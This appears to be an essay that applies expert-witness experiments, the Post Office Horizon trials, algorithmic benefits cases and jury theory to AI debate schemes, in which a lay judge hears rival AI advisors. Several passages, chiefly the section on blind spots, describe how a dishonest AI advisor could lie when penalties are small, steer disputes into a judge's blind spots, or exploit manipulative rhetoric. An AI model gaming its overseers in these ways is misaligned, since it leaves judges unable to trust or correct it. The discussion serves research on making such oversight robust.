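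People seem to have assumed that experts who agreed were telling the truth, which was a good assumption because both experts lied on the same problem only twice. But advisors with assigned sides never agree on the verdict, so a judge in an AI debate could not rely on agreement there. She could rely on agreement about particular facts if the advisors were free to concede them. For example, once the agency's advisor accepts that the field was blank, she can turn to what the program did next.

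Penalties had a much larger effect, and small ones worked about as well as large ones. When eleven people answered, as was typical, the misleading expert gained $1 for each person who chose the wrong answer instead of the right one. A $15 penalty exceeded the $11 gain from fooling everybody, so no lie could be profitable. A $1 penalty only cancelled the gain from fooling one person, yet the experts were nearly as truthful. The students may simply have disliked paying a fine for dishonesty. An AI advisor trained to win might weigh the fine against the gain, and then only the larger penalty would deter it.

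Punishing lies also requires somebody who can recognise them. The experimenters could do this because they knew the correct answers. In the benefits case, an outside body could check whether the advisor had quoted a log correctly, but probably not whether its account of the whole program was honest.

Boudreau and McCubbins compare their checks to cross-examination, but the checks were far more powerful. When the experimenters checked a statement, they replaced it with the right answer if it was false, before the group received it. When a check was certain, the group always received two true statements, even if both experts had tried to lie. A cross-examiner can only cast doubt on a witness, and in Fluet and Lanzi's model may discredit an honest one. A better parallel would be an independent body that holds the agency's records and corrects misquotations before they reach the judge.

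The exchange of reasons comes closest to an AI debate. Each expert could give up to three reasons and respond to the other's, and the group then read the transcript. The expert with an incentive to lie now always lied, so the group always saw two contradictory answers. People still did far better than the control group, and better than with competition alone. They must have learned from the arguments, because the experts were no more honest than before.

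### Who benefits from the arguments?

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) analysed these experiments further in *Competition in the Courtroom*, separating students with higher SAT maths scores from those with lower scores, and easy problems from hard ones. They counted a problem as hard if fewer than half of the control group solved it. The table gives estimated earnings per problem, in cents. Someone who answers every problem earns an average of 7 cents per problem if 57 per cent of their answers are right, and 19 cents if 69 per cent are right.

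| Condition | Lower scorers | Higher scorers | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competition alone | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Experts exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| $1 penalty for each lie | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| 50 per cent chance of a check | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |
| 50 per cent chance of a check, $1 penalty if caught | 20 | 16 | 35 | 43 |

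Competition alone did not help the lower scorers, who earned 7 cents with it and 9 cents without it. Higher scorers could often work out the answer and so tell which expert was lying. Some of the lower scorers had scored as high as the 87th percentile nationally in maths, so a typical citizen might find competing testimony even less useful.

Exchanging reasons clearly raised the earnings of lower scorers, but whether it brought them level with higher scorers is uncertain. When the experts exchanged reasons, lower scorers earned 27 cents and higher scorers 34. Because this difference was not statistically significant, Boudreau and McCubbins say that reasons closed the gap. That claim is too strong, because when experts had to pay $1 for each reason, the gap was 11 cents, hardly smaller than the significant 12-cent gap under competition alone.

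On hard problems, the experts' reasons did not help people, who earned 12 cents with them and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments were too difficult to follow, or that the experts just accused each other of lying. Arguments helped when people could almost have found the answer themselves, and a dispute about an agency's software is unlikely to be that easy. Halving a disagreement is meant to solve this problem by turning a hard question into an easy one, but these experts could not do that in three short exchanges.

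Penalties also helped on hard problems, raising earnings to 36 cents. Occasional checks without a penalty left people worse off on these problems than having no experts. People who knew there was an even chance of a check lost 9 cents per problem, perhaps because they trusted statements that nobody had checked. With a $1 fine for anyone caught, they earned 43 cents. An agency that agreed to random audits but faced no penalty for failing them could mislead people in the same way.

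### Is a second expert better than one?

The control group in those experiments had no experts, so the results don't show whether a second expert adds anything to the first. That is the question that matters for choosing between debate and consultancy. Albertazzi and colleagues tested it with 192 students in Italy, who played in groups of three for 30 rounds.

In each round, two players called senders saw a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero. A third player had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always wanted the guess to be "positive" and the other always wanted "negative", and the guesser knew this. In half of the sessions only the first sender reported a number to the guesser, while in the other half both did. Senders could lie. They gained 800 points if the guesser gave the answer they wanted and lost about 8.3 points for each unit of exaggeration,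 so a lie of up to 96 units could be worth telling.

Guessers were right 72.2 per cent of the time with one sender and 74.0 per cent with two. The second report did not significantly raise their earnings, and the total spent on lying roughly doubled. Guessers were right 95 per cent of the time when both senders reported numbers with the same sign, but only 49 per cent when the signs conflicted, which is no better than chance.

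In theory, the guessers could have got every round right. With one sender, for example, they could have believed a positive report only if it was at least 96, because no sender with a negative number would gain from exaggerating that far. But they followed no such clear rule, and were sometimes too trusting and sometimes too suspicious. A lay judge might make the same mistakes if she had to work out how much each advisor was exaggerating.

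The two research groups' results conflict less than they appear to. Boudreau and McCubbins compared two experts with none, so a single expert might have produced part of their gain. Their participants could also use some knowledge of maths to test what they heard, while the guessers in Italy knew nothing about the number except what the senders reported. The Italian senders also could not give reasons. Both groups found that people did well when the experts agreed and gained little or nothing when the experts contradicted each other without giving reasons. In Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, contradictory answers became useful when the experts gave arguments for them, at least on easy problems. Like the Italian guessers, the benefits judge would know which way each advisor leans, but she would hear reasons and, with disclosure, could look at the file.

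Other laboratory studies also give mixed results. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson let several informed senders tell a receiver anything they liked without penalty. The receiver could in theory have learned everything, and in particular settings did, but usually the senders exaggerated and the receiver learned only part of the truth. Albertazzi and colleagues cite two experiments from 2019 in which consulting an additional expert did not improve decisions, and one from 2015 in which two senders conveyed more information than one.

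They also cite a 2021 experiment by Sheth in which senders could withhold information but not misstate it. Competition significantly increased disclosure and left receivers better off, although senders still withheld some information. These conditions are close to those Milgrom and Roberts assumed, and they resemble the story experiments with AI debaters, which used verified quotations. An institution that wants rival advisors to be worth their cost should probably start by making its records hard to misquote.

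### Can jurors spot bad science?

A juror who hears two scientists disagree might learn to recognise weak research, or she might just trust both of them less. Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tried to separate these effects in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). People acting as jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The researchers varied the quality of that expert's methods, whether the prosecution called its own expert, and whether the prosecution's expert discussed the flaws in the defence expert's methods.

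The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but no better at noticing when the defence expert's methods were poor. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods, so pointing out a real flaw helped jurors no more than merely disagreeing.

General distrust of experts hurts whichever side needs the judge to believe its expert, which in that trial was the defence. If the claimant had to prove that her cut was unlawful, the agency's advisor could win by making every explanation of the program seem doubtful. The agency would lose that advantage if it had the burden of proof, because confusion would then count against it.

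AI debates may do somewhat better than this. In the technology debates run by Carro and colleagues, people abandoned wrong answers more readily than right ones, so they were not just losing faith in both debaters. But they only had to choose between two simple statements of fact. A person needs to know what a sound method looks like to judge whether a study used one or whether a test of an agency's program was fair.

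Jurors also have some reason to distrust partisan experts. In a study described in UVA Health's *Bias in the Courtroom*, researchers trained 118 experts for two days and then paid them to assess the same four files on sexually violent offenders. Half the experts believed they were working for the prosecution and half for the defence. The two groups' scores differed significantly on two scales that courts widely use.

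*Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* describes two experiments in which partisan lawyers interviewed witnesses before a trial. The witnesses tended to slant their testimony towards the lawyer's client, though less reliably when the lawyer was not very manipulative. The slant influenced people who later heard the testimony without knowing the facts. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article on the psychology of legal roles, argues that playing a partisan role changes how people interpret the evidence, so they may mislead a court while believing what they say.

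The same thing could happen to the evidence that AI advisors argue about. Suppose the agency and the claimant each hire someone to read a thousand old files and count how many the program got wrong. Each count would probably favor the client who paid for it, even if both readers were honest. A court could avoid this by giving the files to readers who do not know which side asked for the count.

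## What happened when courts had to judge automated systems?

Courts have had to decide whether to trust an institution's software. In England, two trials nine years apart examined the same accounting system, with an expert on each side both times. The software's critics lost the first trial and won the second.

The Post Office, a state-owned company, introduced the Horizon system in all its branches in 2000. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most of these branches. The Post Office was only partly automated, because its managers and lawyers decided whom to pursue. But they relied on Horizon's figures, and the people they accused could not see how Horizon had produced those figures.

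Every four or five weeks, each branch compared its cash and stock with what Horizon had recorded. Suppose a branch starts with £10,000 in cash, takes in £50,000 and pays out £45,000. Horizon's records should then show £15,000. If the branch has only £13,000, Horizon shows a £2,000 shortfall. The Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to repay it. But the shortfall looks the same whether somebody stole the money, somebody miscounted it, or Horizon recorded a transaction that never happened.

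Horizon sometimes recorded transactions that never happened. *The Post Office Horizon IT scandal* (Christie, 2020) describes a Scottish branch where the screen froze as a user was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key repeatedly, not knowing that each press recorded another £8,000, and the branch ended up £24,000 short.

Horizon handled about six million transactions a day, according to *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019). Most of its calculations were simple sums, but it served thousands of branches and hundreds of outside organisations, and engineers kept adding to it. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors used Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people. The Post Office, the supposed victim, brought about 700 of these prosecutions itself.

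### A presumption that the computer is right

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal court to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it had not.

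The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned. The prosecution must then prove that the evidence is reliable. But the defendant usually has to show a possible malfunction without the records that would reveal a fault. Under Shin's model, the burden of proof should instead fall on the better-informed side.

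Christie, who spent years auditing and testing financial software, calls the presumption absurd. He thinks nobody can be certain they fully control complex software, so a court should ask whether its owner took every reasonable step to keep control. The owner can answer with evidence, such as test results and records of who changed what.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In October 2010 she went on trial before a jury, accused of stealing £74,609. She had admitted false accounting, which hid the shortfalls, but denied taking any money. The prosecution had no direct evidence that she had taken it, so its case depended heavily on Horizon's figures.

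The defence's expert, Charles McLachlan, could study transaction records from the defendant's branch but not the full log of errors kept by Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, so he could do little more than suggest ways the system might have failed. The prosecution's expert, Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system well, rejected his suggestions. The defence repeatedly asked for more information about faults, but the court refused to halt the trial for lack of it.

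The jury heard about one known bug, but Jenkins testified that it had not affected Misra's branch. The prosecution also argued that she would have noticed a computer problem. Nine years later, a High Court judge found that Horizon did not alert sub-postmasters to its bugs and that some bugs had gone undiscovered for years.

By the time of the trial, Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of another bug, which affected at least 62 branches and could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when they did not. Neither told the defence. The bug was in a newer version of Horizon that Misra had never used, so it could not have caused her losses. But it would have shown the jury that Horizon could get a branch's accounts wrong without the user noticing.

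The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and those of 38 others, because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems properly.

Her trial resembled a debate in that two experts could answer each other. But in the story experiments both debaters could read the story, while McLachlan was more like a debater who had seen only a few pages of it.

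### The fight over the error log

In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 sub-postmasters sued together. Therium, a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, paid for their case. The Post Office spent public money on its defence. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the sub-postmasters, says in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that it spent more than £100 million defending Horizon.

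The High Court held a separate trial in 2019 on whether Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The judge, Peter Fraser, described the claimants' difficulty in getting evidence in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019). Before the case began, the claimants had asked for Fujitsu's "known error log" by name. The Post Office's solicitors replied that such documents were irrelevant, "if they exist". They later accepted that the log existed but said it was irrelevant to the claim, and then said it belonged to Fujitsu and was outside the Post Office's control.

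At a hearing in 2017, the Post Office's barrister told Fraser that the log covered matters such as a printer that needed a kick. But the barrister suggested letting the experts inspect it, which avoided a long legal argument. Fraser eventually concluded that the Post Office had been entitled to the log all along under its contract with Fujitsu.

The log turned out to be a comprehensive record of the faults Fujitsu knew about. Even the Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, called it "a rich source of evidence". The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, noticed that its entries referred to other records, in which engineers tracked their work on each problem. Nobody had told him about these records. The Post Office handed over more than 218,000 of them two weeks before the experts' reports were due.

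In the game run by Block and colleagues, the adversarial procedure did better once the party in the right had a clue about what the other side was hiding. The sub-postmasters had such clues. They knew the log's name, and Second Sight, a firm that had earlier investigated Horizon, had written about Fujitsu memoranda identifying a bug. Coyne then found the engineers' records through the log.

The Post Office kept disclosing documents during and after the trial. Fujitsu had said it didn't keep old versions of log entries. In autumn 2019, months after the last hearing, it admitted that it did, and the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 more, which Fraser did not use in reaching his decision.

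### What the experts agreed

The two experts met before the trial and signed four joint statements. In the first, in September 2018, they agreed that bugs had caused actual discrepancies in branch accounts. They also agreed that Horizon's automatic checks had sometimes failed, and that sub-postmasters could not always find the cause of a shortfall from the reports available to them. By the second, they agreed there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts.

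Coyne and Worden still disagreed about how much the bugs mattered. Coyne traced the effects of individual faults, and he and his team examined about 7,500 records, nearly ten times as many as Worden. Worden used the system's design to estimate how often it would go wrong. Christie says Worden tried to persuade the judge that the odds of Horizon having caused any particular error were two in a million.

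A figure like that shows only how rare bugs are, which alone is very little help to a court deciding whether theft caused a shortfall. Suppose that in three million monthly branch accounts, bugs cause six large shortfalls and theft causes another six. The chance that a randomly chosen account has a shortfall caused by a bug is two in a million. But the court sees only the 12 accounts with shortfalls, and bugs caused half of them. To judge how likely theft is, the court needs to compare how often each cause produces a shortfall.

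Fraser rejected the statistical argument. In his view, it amounted to the claim that Horizon was mostly right most of the time, which did not help anyone decide whether a bug had affected a particular branch in a particular month.

### How the judge chose between them

Fraser also doubted Worden's independence. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's witnesses at first denied it, and Worden wrote that he had "established" that such changes would be visible. Fujitsu's witnesses later admitted that Roll was right, but Worden did not fully retract his opinion.

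Worden had also relied heavily on information from Jenkins, the engineer who testified against Misra, and had not always said so. Jenkins did not give evidence in 2019, so the claimants' lawyers could not question him.

Worden had also narrowed the question. The court had asked whether bugs could cause shortfalls, but if a bug caused a loss of £999.99 and the Post Office later refunded it, he did not count the bug as having affected the accounts.

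Under cross-examination, Coyne reduced his count of bugs with lasting effects from 29 to 13 and then raised it to 21. A Scottish judge had criticised his evidence in another case the year before. Fraser read that judgment and decided that Coyne had not repeated the faults it described. Fraser also credited Worden with finding some bugs himself.

Fraser compared the experts' conclusions with other evidence, so he did not have to rely on their credibility alone. He had testimony from people who had used or built Horizon, and notes that Fujitsu's engineers had written years earlier, with no trial in mind. One engineer wrote in 2006 that a problem "has been around for years". All this evidence supported the same conclusion.

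He found that bugs had caused shortfalls many times and that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He called the robustness of its replacement questionable, though both experts agreed that the version introduced in 2017 was much better. He did not decide whether a bug had caused any particular person's shortfall. The court had left that for later trials, but the parties settled first. The Post Office paid £57.75 million, but legal costs and the funder's share left the claimants only about £12 million, or roughly £20,000 each.

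Expert witnesses in English courts owe their first duty to the court, whichever side pays them, so Fraser could trust Worden less for being partisan. A judge in an AI debate could not use partisanship this way, because both advisors would be assigned a side to argue. She would have to depend more on records that she, or somebody neutral, could check.

### What the two trials can tell us

| | Misra, 2010 | *Bates*, 2019 |
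|---|---|---|
| Who decided | A jury | One judge |
| Main question | Did she steal the money? | Could Horizon have caused shortfalls? |
| Burden of proof | On the prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt | On the claimants, on the balance of probabilities |
| People challenging Horizon | One | 555 |
| What their expert could study | Records from one branch and limited information about faults | Thousands of error reports |
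| Fujitsu engineers who testified | Jenkins, for the prosecution | Current staff for the Post Office, and Roll for the claimants |

The burden of proof favoured Misra, because she only needed the jury to have a reasonable doubt, whereas the claimants in *Bates* had to show that they were probably right. But she lacked the evidence that might have created that doubt. The comparison suggests that disclosure mattered greatly, and that letting each side call an expert achieves little if only one expert knows where the system has failed.

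The two cases are not a controlled test of disclosure, however, because the second also had a different kind of decision-maker, far more money and hundreds of people with similar complaints. A jury could dismiss one sub-postmistress as dishonest more easily than a judge could dismiss 555 claimants. The claimants also had Roll's testimony. An interruption in the trial gave the experts almost 11 weeks to consider the witnesses' evidence before giving their own.

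*Bates* itself provides stronger evidence for disclosure, because the parties stayed the same while the available records changed. Before the experts saw the error log, the Post Office maintained that nothing in it could affect the accuracy of a branch's accounts. Afterwards, its own expert accepted that there were 11 bugs. Fraser thought that without the log, neither the experts nor the court would have known the extent of the problem.

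Disclosure still wouldn't have been enough for a claimant who couldn't afford to have someone read 7,500 records. AI advisors might change that by searching such records cheaply. The log would also have suited a debate between advisors, because one could point the judge to a single entry in which an engineer admitted a fault.

The Post Office also failed to use evidence it already had access to. Horizon kept a secure record of everything users typed. Both experts agreed that the Post Office did not consult the full record before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. An independent official with access to those files might have prevented some prosecutions without any debate.

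### Has the law changed?

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. This would exclude evidence that a device merely records, in which the ministry included photographs, emails and breathalyser readings. The ministry did not want simply to restore section 69, because it thought the section could now cover everything from bank software to text messages.

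PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, considered both section 69 and the presumption outdated. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, nevertheless proposed restoring section 69 in an amendment reproduced by Parallel Parliament. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, treats such a safeguard as even more important now that AI and deepfakes are reaching the courts.

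In March 2026 Chakrabarti proposed a more flexible version in the House of Lords. The text in Parallel Parliament would have abolished the presumption and required court rules to give people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The government preferred to change court procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but complained that changing procedure would leave the "absurdity" of the presumption in place.

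Baroness Kidron asked how people could prove a fault without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Abolishing the presumption would require the prosecution to show that its software was reliable, but it could do so with an expert like Jenkins unless the defence could also see the error logs.

The presumption still appears to be the law in England and Wales. Courts are also still dealing with Capture, a program some branches used before Horizon. In 2026 the Post Office opposed the first appeal against a conviction based on it. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe. A right to disclosure is of little use if the institution has not kept the records. Beamish told the Lords that when he first raised the issue, the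 Post Office said it had no information about Capture, so campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked.

### Home care, teachers and childcare benefits

Horizon recorded transactions and added them up. Other disputed systems score people or decide what they should receive, so a court may have to judge both whether the formula is sensible and whether the software follows it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* summarises several such cases.

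In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using a scoring tool to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could have. Nearly half of them lost a large part of their care. Officials defended the tool as "much more objective" than human assessors. Only after legal aid lawyers sued did the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial reveal that the tool allotted too few hours and failed to account for some medical conditions.

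A federal court ruled that Arkansas had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, and a state court invalidated the tool. The state replaced it in 2019. In a 2023 settlement, the state agreed to pay damages and to explain future cuts in detail. Such an explanation would have told the claimant in the benefits case whose income the agency had counted.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in 2012, people with disabilities in Idaho challenged a formula that set their care budgets. The state refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs argued that this left them with no fair way to contest a cut. They eventually obtained the formula through the court, and the disclosure exposed a weakness in how it was built. Their lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, later said that officials had discarded about two thirds of their historical records as unreliable and built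 the formula from the rest.

Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula and improve appeals. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The work was still incomplete in 2026, fourteen years after the case began.

The Houston teachers' case ended without anyone establishing whether the software was accurate. The school district used a commercial program, EVAAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers sued in 2014 because they could lose their jobs over scores they could not check, while the district said the method was a trade secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their due process claim to go to trial. The district then settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not challenge.

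The argument in court therefore revealed a fault in the procedure. It was a useful victory that didn't require the judge to understand the statistics, but the teachers still did not learn whether their scores had been right.

*Bates* suggests a way around trade secrecy. Coyne inspected the error log at Fujitsu's premises, and this record of past failures helped him most. A company can often disclose its error reports without publishing its formula, and a court can let experts examine the formula in confidence. Confidential access would help the judge decide the case, but the public would have to trust the experts' account.

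Dutch courts did much less to expose the childcare benefits scandal. Between 2013 and 2019, the tax authority wrongly demanded repayments from families, and its algorithm treated foreign or dual nationality as a sign of risk. Many parents appealed, but until 2019 the country's highest administrative court supported the authority's strict approach, under which a small error could cost a family its entire allowance. A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a 2019 audit confirmed the discrimination. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government resigned in 2021.

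A family's own appeal could hardly have revealed that the algorithm singled out foreigners, because that pattern appears only when someone compares many files. Auditors could do that, but a judge deciding one repayment at a time would see only a parent with incomplete paperwork. Debates between AI advisors would have the same limitation if each dealt with a single benefit cut.

### Forty-three disputes

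*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* collects 43 disputes over AI from several countries, including these four cases. The disputes range from welfare systems and facial recognition to copyright and a hunger strike against an AI company. In 16 of them, the institution tried to avoid scrutiny, often by citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements.

The outcomes in the collection look fairly encouraging. In 16 cases, the institution abandoned the disputed system or project. People received compensation or recovered their losses in only seven cases, although not every dispute involved losses to particular people. Institutions gave in most quickly when the harm was obvious and they had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, the British government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades, because it could use teachers' assessments instead.

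These figures do not show how often challenges succeed. The researchers looked for disputes in news reports, a database of AI incidents and two earlier academic studies, one of them about institutions that had stopped using algorithms. They reduced 87 candidates to 43, adding cases until new ones revealed nothing different. This is a sensible way to find the range of tactics and outcomes, but it favours well-known disputes and probably overstates how often institutions abandon algorithms. It also leaves out people who received a wrong decision and gave up.

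The durations are also hard to interpret. The researchers recorded 13 disputes as ending in the year they began, and about 16 as still going on in 2026. But some of the disputes that ended quickly had failed, such as the hunger strike, which the company ignored. The researchers counted a lawsuit over McDonald's time-tracking software as finished within a year, although they wrote in their summary that it started in 2014 and was still under way.

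## Does a jury judge better than one person?

A court that puts a debate before ordinary people has to decide how many should hear it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for having several. His jury theorem covers a question with one right answer, which the jurors settle by majority vote. It assumes that each juror has the same chance, *p*, of voting for the right answer, and that jurors make their mistakes independently. If *p* is above one half, a bigger jury is more likely to be right, and a very big one is almost certain to be. If *p* is below one half, a bigger jury is more likely to be wrong.

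With three jurors, the majority is right if all three or exactly two of them are right, which has a probability of *p*<sup>3</sup> + 3*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*). In the technology experiment by Carro and colleagues, 41.3 per cent of people chose the right answer before a debate and 57.6 per cent after it. The table shows, in per cent, how often juries of such people would be right if their mistakes were independent.

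| One juror | Three jurors | Eleven jurors | 101 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.3 | 37 | 28 | 4 |
| 57.6 | 61 | 70 | 94 |

A debate that raises one person's accuracy by 16 points could therefore raise a large jury's by 90 points. But this depends on people really being right more than half the time, which the experiment did not establish. If they are only guessing, a jury of any size is no more accurate than one person.

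The majority verdict of three jurors is right less than four percentage points more often than one juror's, because most of their verdicts would be split. If each juror is right 57.6 per cent of the time, they split two to one in 73 per cent of cases, and those verdicts are right only as often as a single juror's. The whole gain comes from the unanimous verdicts, which are right 71 per cent of the time.

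A court could respond by upholding a benefit cut only if all three jurors think it lawful. If the jurors were equally accurate whichever side was right, the court would strike down 92 per cent of unlawful cuts but uphold only 19 per cent of lawful ones. Milder rules of this kind are very old. *When consensus acquits*, a paper on how courts vote, describes how the Mishnah, an early code of Jewish law, required a majority of two to convict but a majority of only one to acquit.

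### When jurors make the same mistake

Jurors hear the same advisors and often start from the same assumptions, so their mistakes overlap. Carro and colleagues sorted people into 72 groups of three. Individually, these people were right about 61 per cent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes independent mistakes, predicts that their majority votes would be right 66 per cent of the time, but they were right 62.5 per cent of the time. With so few groups, chance could explain the shortfall, but so could overlapping mistakes.

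Jurors who are right more than half the time on average may still usually get some kinds of question wrong. Suppose half of all disputes with the benefits agency are easy, and each juror decides 80 per cent of them correctly. The other half involve a common misunderstanding, such as the belief that everyone at an address belongs to one household, and each juror decides only 35 per cent of those correctly. One juror is then right 57.5 per cent of the time overall, and a jury of three is right 59 per cent of the time. A jury of 101 gets nearly all the easy disputes right and nearly all the others wrong, so it is right only about half the time, less often than one person.

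Statisticians measure the overlap by the correlation between two jurors' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the jurors always err together. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of wrong votes varies in a jury of *K* members who each err with probability ε:

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ]/*K*.

By this measure, *K* jurors are worth *K*/[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ρ is 0.25, twelve jurors are worth 3.2 independent jurors, and a thousand are worth just under four. Past a certain size, a court would gain more by finding jurors who think differently from one another than by adding jurors.

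### Steering towards the blind spot

In a debate, the advisors choose which point to dispute, so even a rare mistake that jurors share can do more damage than it would if disputes reached them at random. Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots, and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. Juries help if jurors' errors are fairly unrelated, but if jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

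Carro and colleagues describe a second paper on the subject, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. In the paper's analysis, how judges do on the worst claims an advisor can reach is crucial. Experiments that assign the advisors fixed statements, as Carro and colleagues' did, measure only how judges do on average.

A simple example shows why the make-up of the jury matters. Suppose the public has three equal groups, each with its own blind spot. People are right 20 per cent of the time on questions in their blind spot and 90 per cent of the time on all others. A dishonest advisor knows who is judging and can steer the dispute to any question. Against one judge, it picks a question in her blind spot, and she is right 20 per cent of the time. Three jurors from the same group do worse, at 10 per cent. With one juror from each group,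 any blind spot the advisor picks affects only one of them, and the jury is right 85 per cent of the time.

Three people drawn at random from this public would include one from each group only 22 per cent of the time. A court would have to choose jurors for their differences, so it would need to know which differences matter. If all three groups also shared a fourth blind spot, the advisor would use that one instead, and the mixed jury would be right only 10 per cent of the time.

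Most people probably share some weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that manipulative rhetoric moved people's verdicts towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the likely causes of systematic error. It leaves open whether pooling people's judgements, weighting them by confidence or letting people talk first would improve the training of AI.

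### Allowing for some errors

Another approach is to design the debate to work despite the judge's blind spots. In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, assumed that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, and that nobody knows which ones. One advisor defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may replace the judge's answers to any set of questions with answers of its choice, as long as the set makes up no more than ε of all questions. If both advisors have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that would hold up no matter which questions, up to that share, the judge got wrong.

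Irving suggests saving a copy of the attacker at the start of the debate to stop the attacker from picking new questions as the debate goes on. The copy decides which answers to replace, and testing it on a random sample of questions shows whether it replaces too many.

This attack would not overturn a claim that has much more evidence than it needs. For example, the claim might be that the agency's program misread at least 15,000 of 1,048,576 files, when it actually misread 30,000. If ε is 1 per cent, the attacker can change the answers for at most 10,485 files, which still leaves more than 19,000 misread. But the claimant's case depends on how the program treats a blank field. If fewer than one question in a hundred concerns blank fields, the attacker can change every answer that matters to her. A commenter on Irving's post gave a computer science example of the same problem.

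Irving also points out that "a small share of questions" can mean a share of the questions people normally ask or a share of those that trained advisors bring to the judges. Judges might be wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but the advisors could bring nearly every dispute to that 1 per cent. How to set ε is also unclear, because the hard questions have no answer key. One suggestion in the discussion under the post is to have larger, more expert teams spend longer on the questions. Another is to raise ε until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly, but this would leave the judges' real error rate unknown.

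### How often are real juries right?

Researchers rarely know the correct verdict in a real trial, so they compare juries with the judges who heard the same evidence. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials if there had been no jury. The table gives the results as percentages of all trials, counting each deadlocked jury as half an acquittal and half a conviction.

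| | Jury acquitted | Jury convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have acquitted | 14 | 3 |
| Judge would have convicted | 19 | 64 |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 per cent of trials, and when they disagreed, the jury was usually the more lenient. In 2005 Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues partly repeated the study with newer trials from four American courts and found about the same rate of agreement.

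That rate is less impressive than it looks, because the judges would have convicted 83 per cent of defendants and the juries convicted 67 per cent. If each had convicted at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 61 per cent of the time.

Agreement between judge and jury can't prove accuracy either, because they hear the same witnesses and lack the same documents, so they may be wrong together. A second opinion helps only with mistakes that the second person might not share. If someone had asked the judge in Seema Misra's trial for a separate verdict on whether she stole from the Post Office, the judge would have relied on the same engineer's testimony, without the full error log.

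Disagreement between judge and jury is more informative than agreement, because in a case with one correct verdict, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree in 22 trials out of 100, they make at least 22 errors between them, so their average accuracy is at most 89 per cent. Every trial in which both are wrong lowers it further. In 2007, the statistician Bruce Spencer used disagreement to estimate that juries were right in no more than 87 per cent of a set of recent American trials, without assuming that the judge was correct. He did not regard those trials as representative.

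We should not expect a panel of citizens hearing AI advisors to be as accurate as those juries, which usually had twelve members who heard live witnesses and deliberated until they agreed. Most of their cases also concerned what a person had done, but a dispute over an agency's software could easily depend on scientific methods, which mock jurors judged poorly in the experiment on opposing experts.

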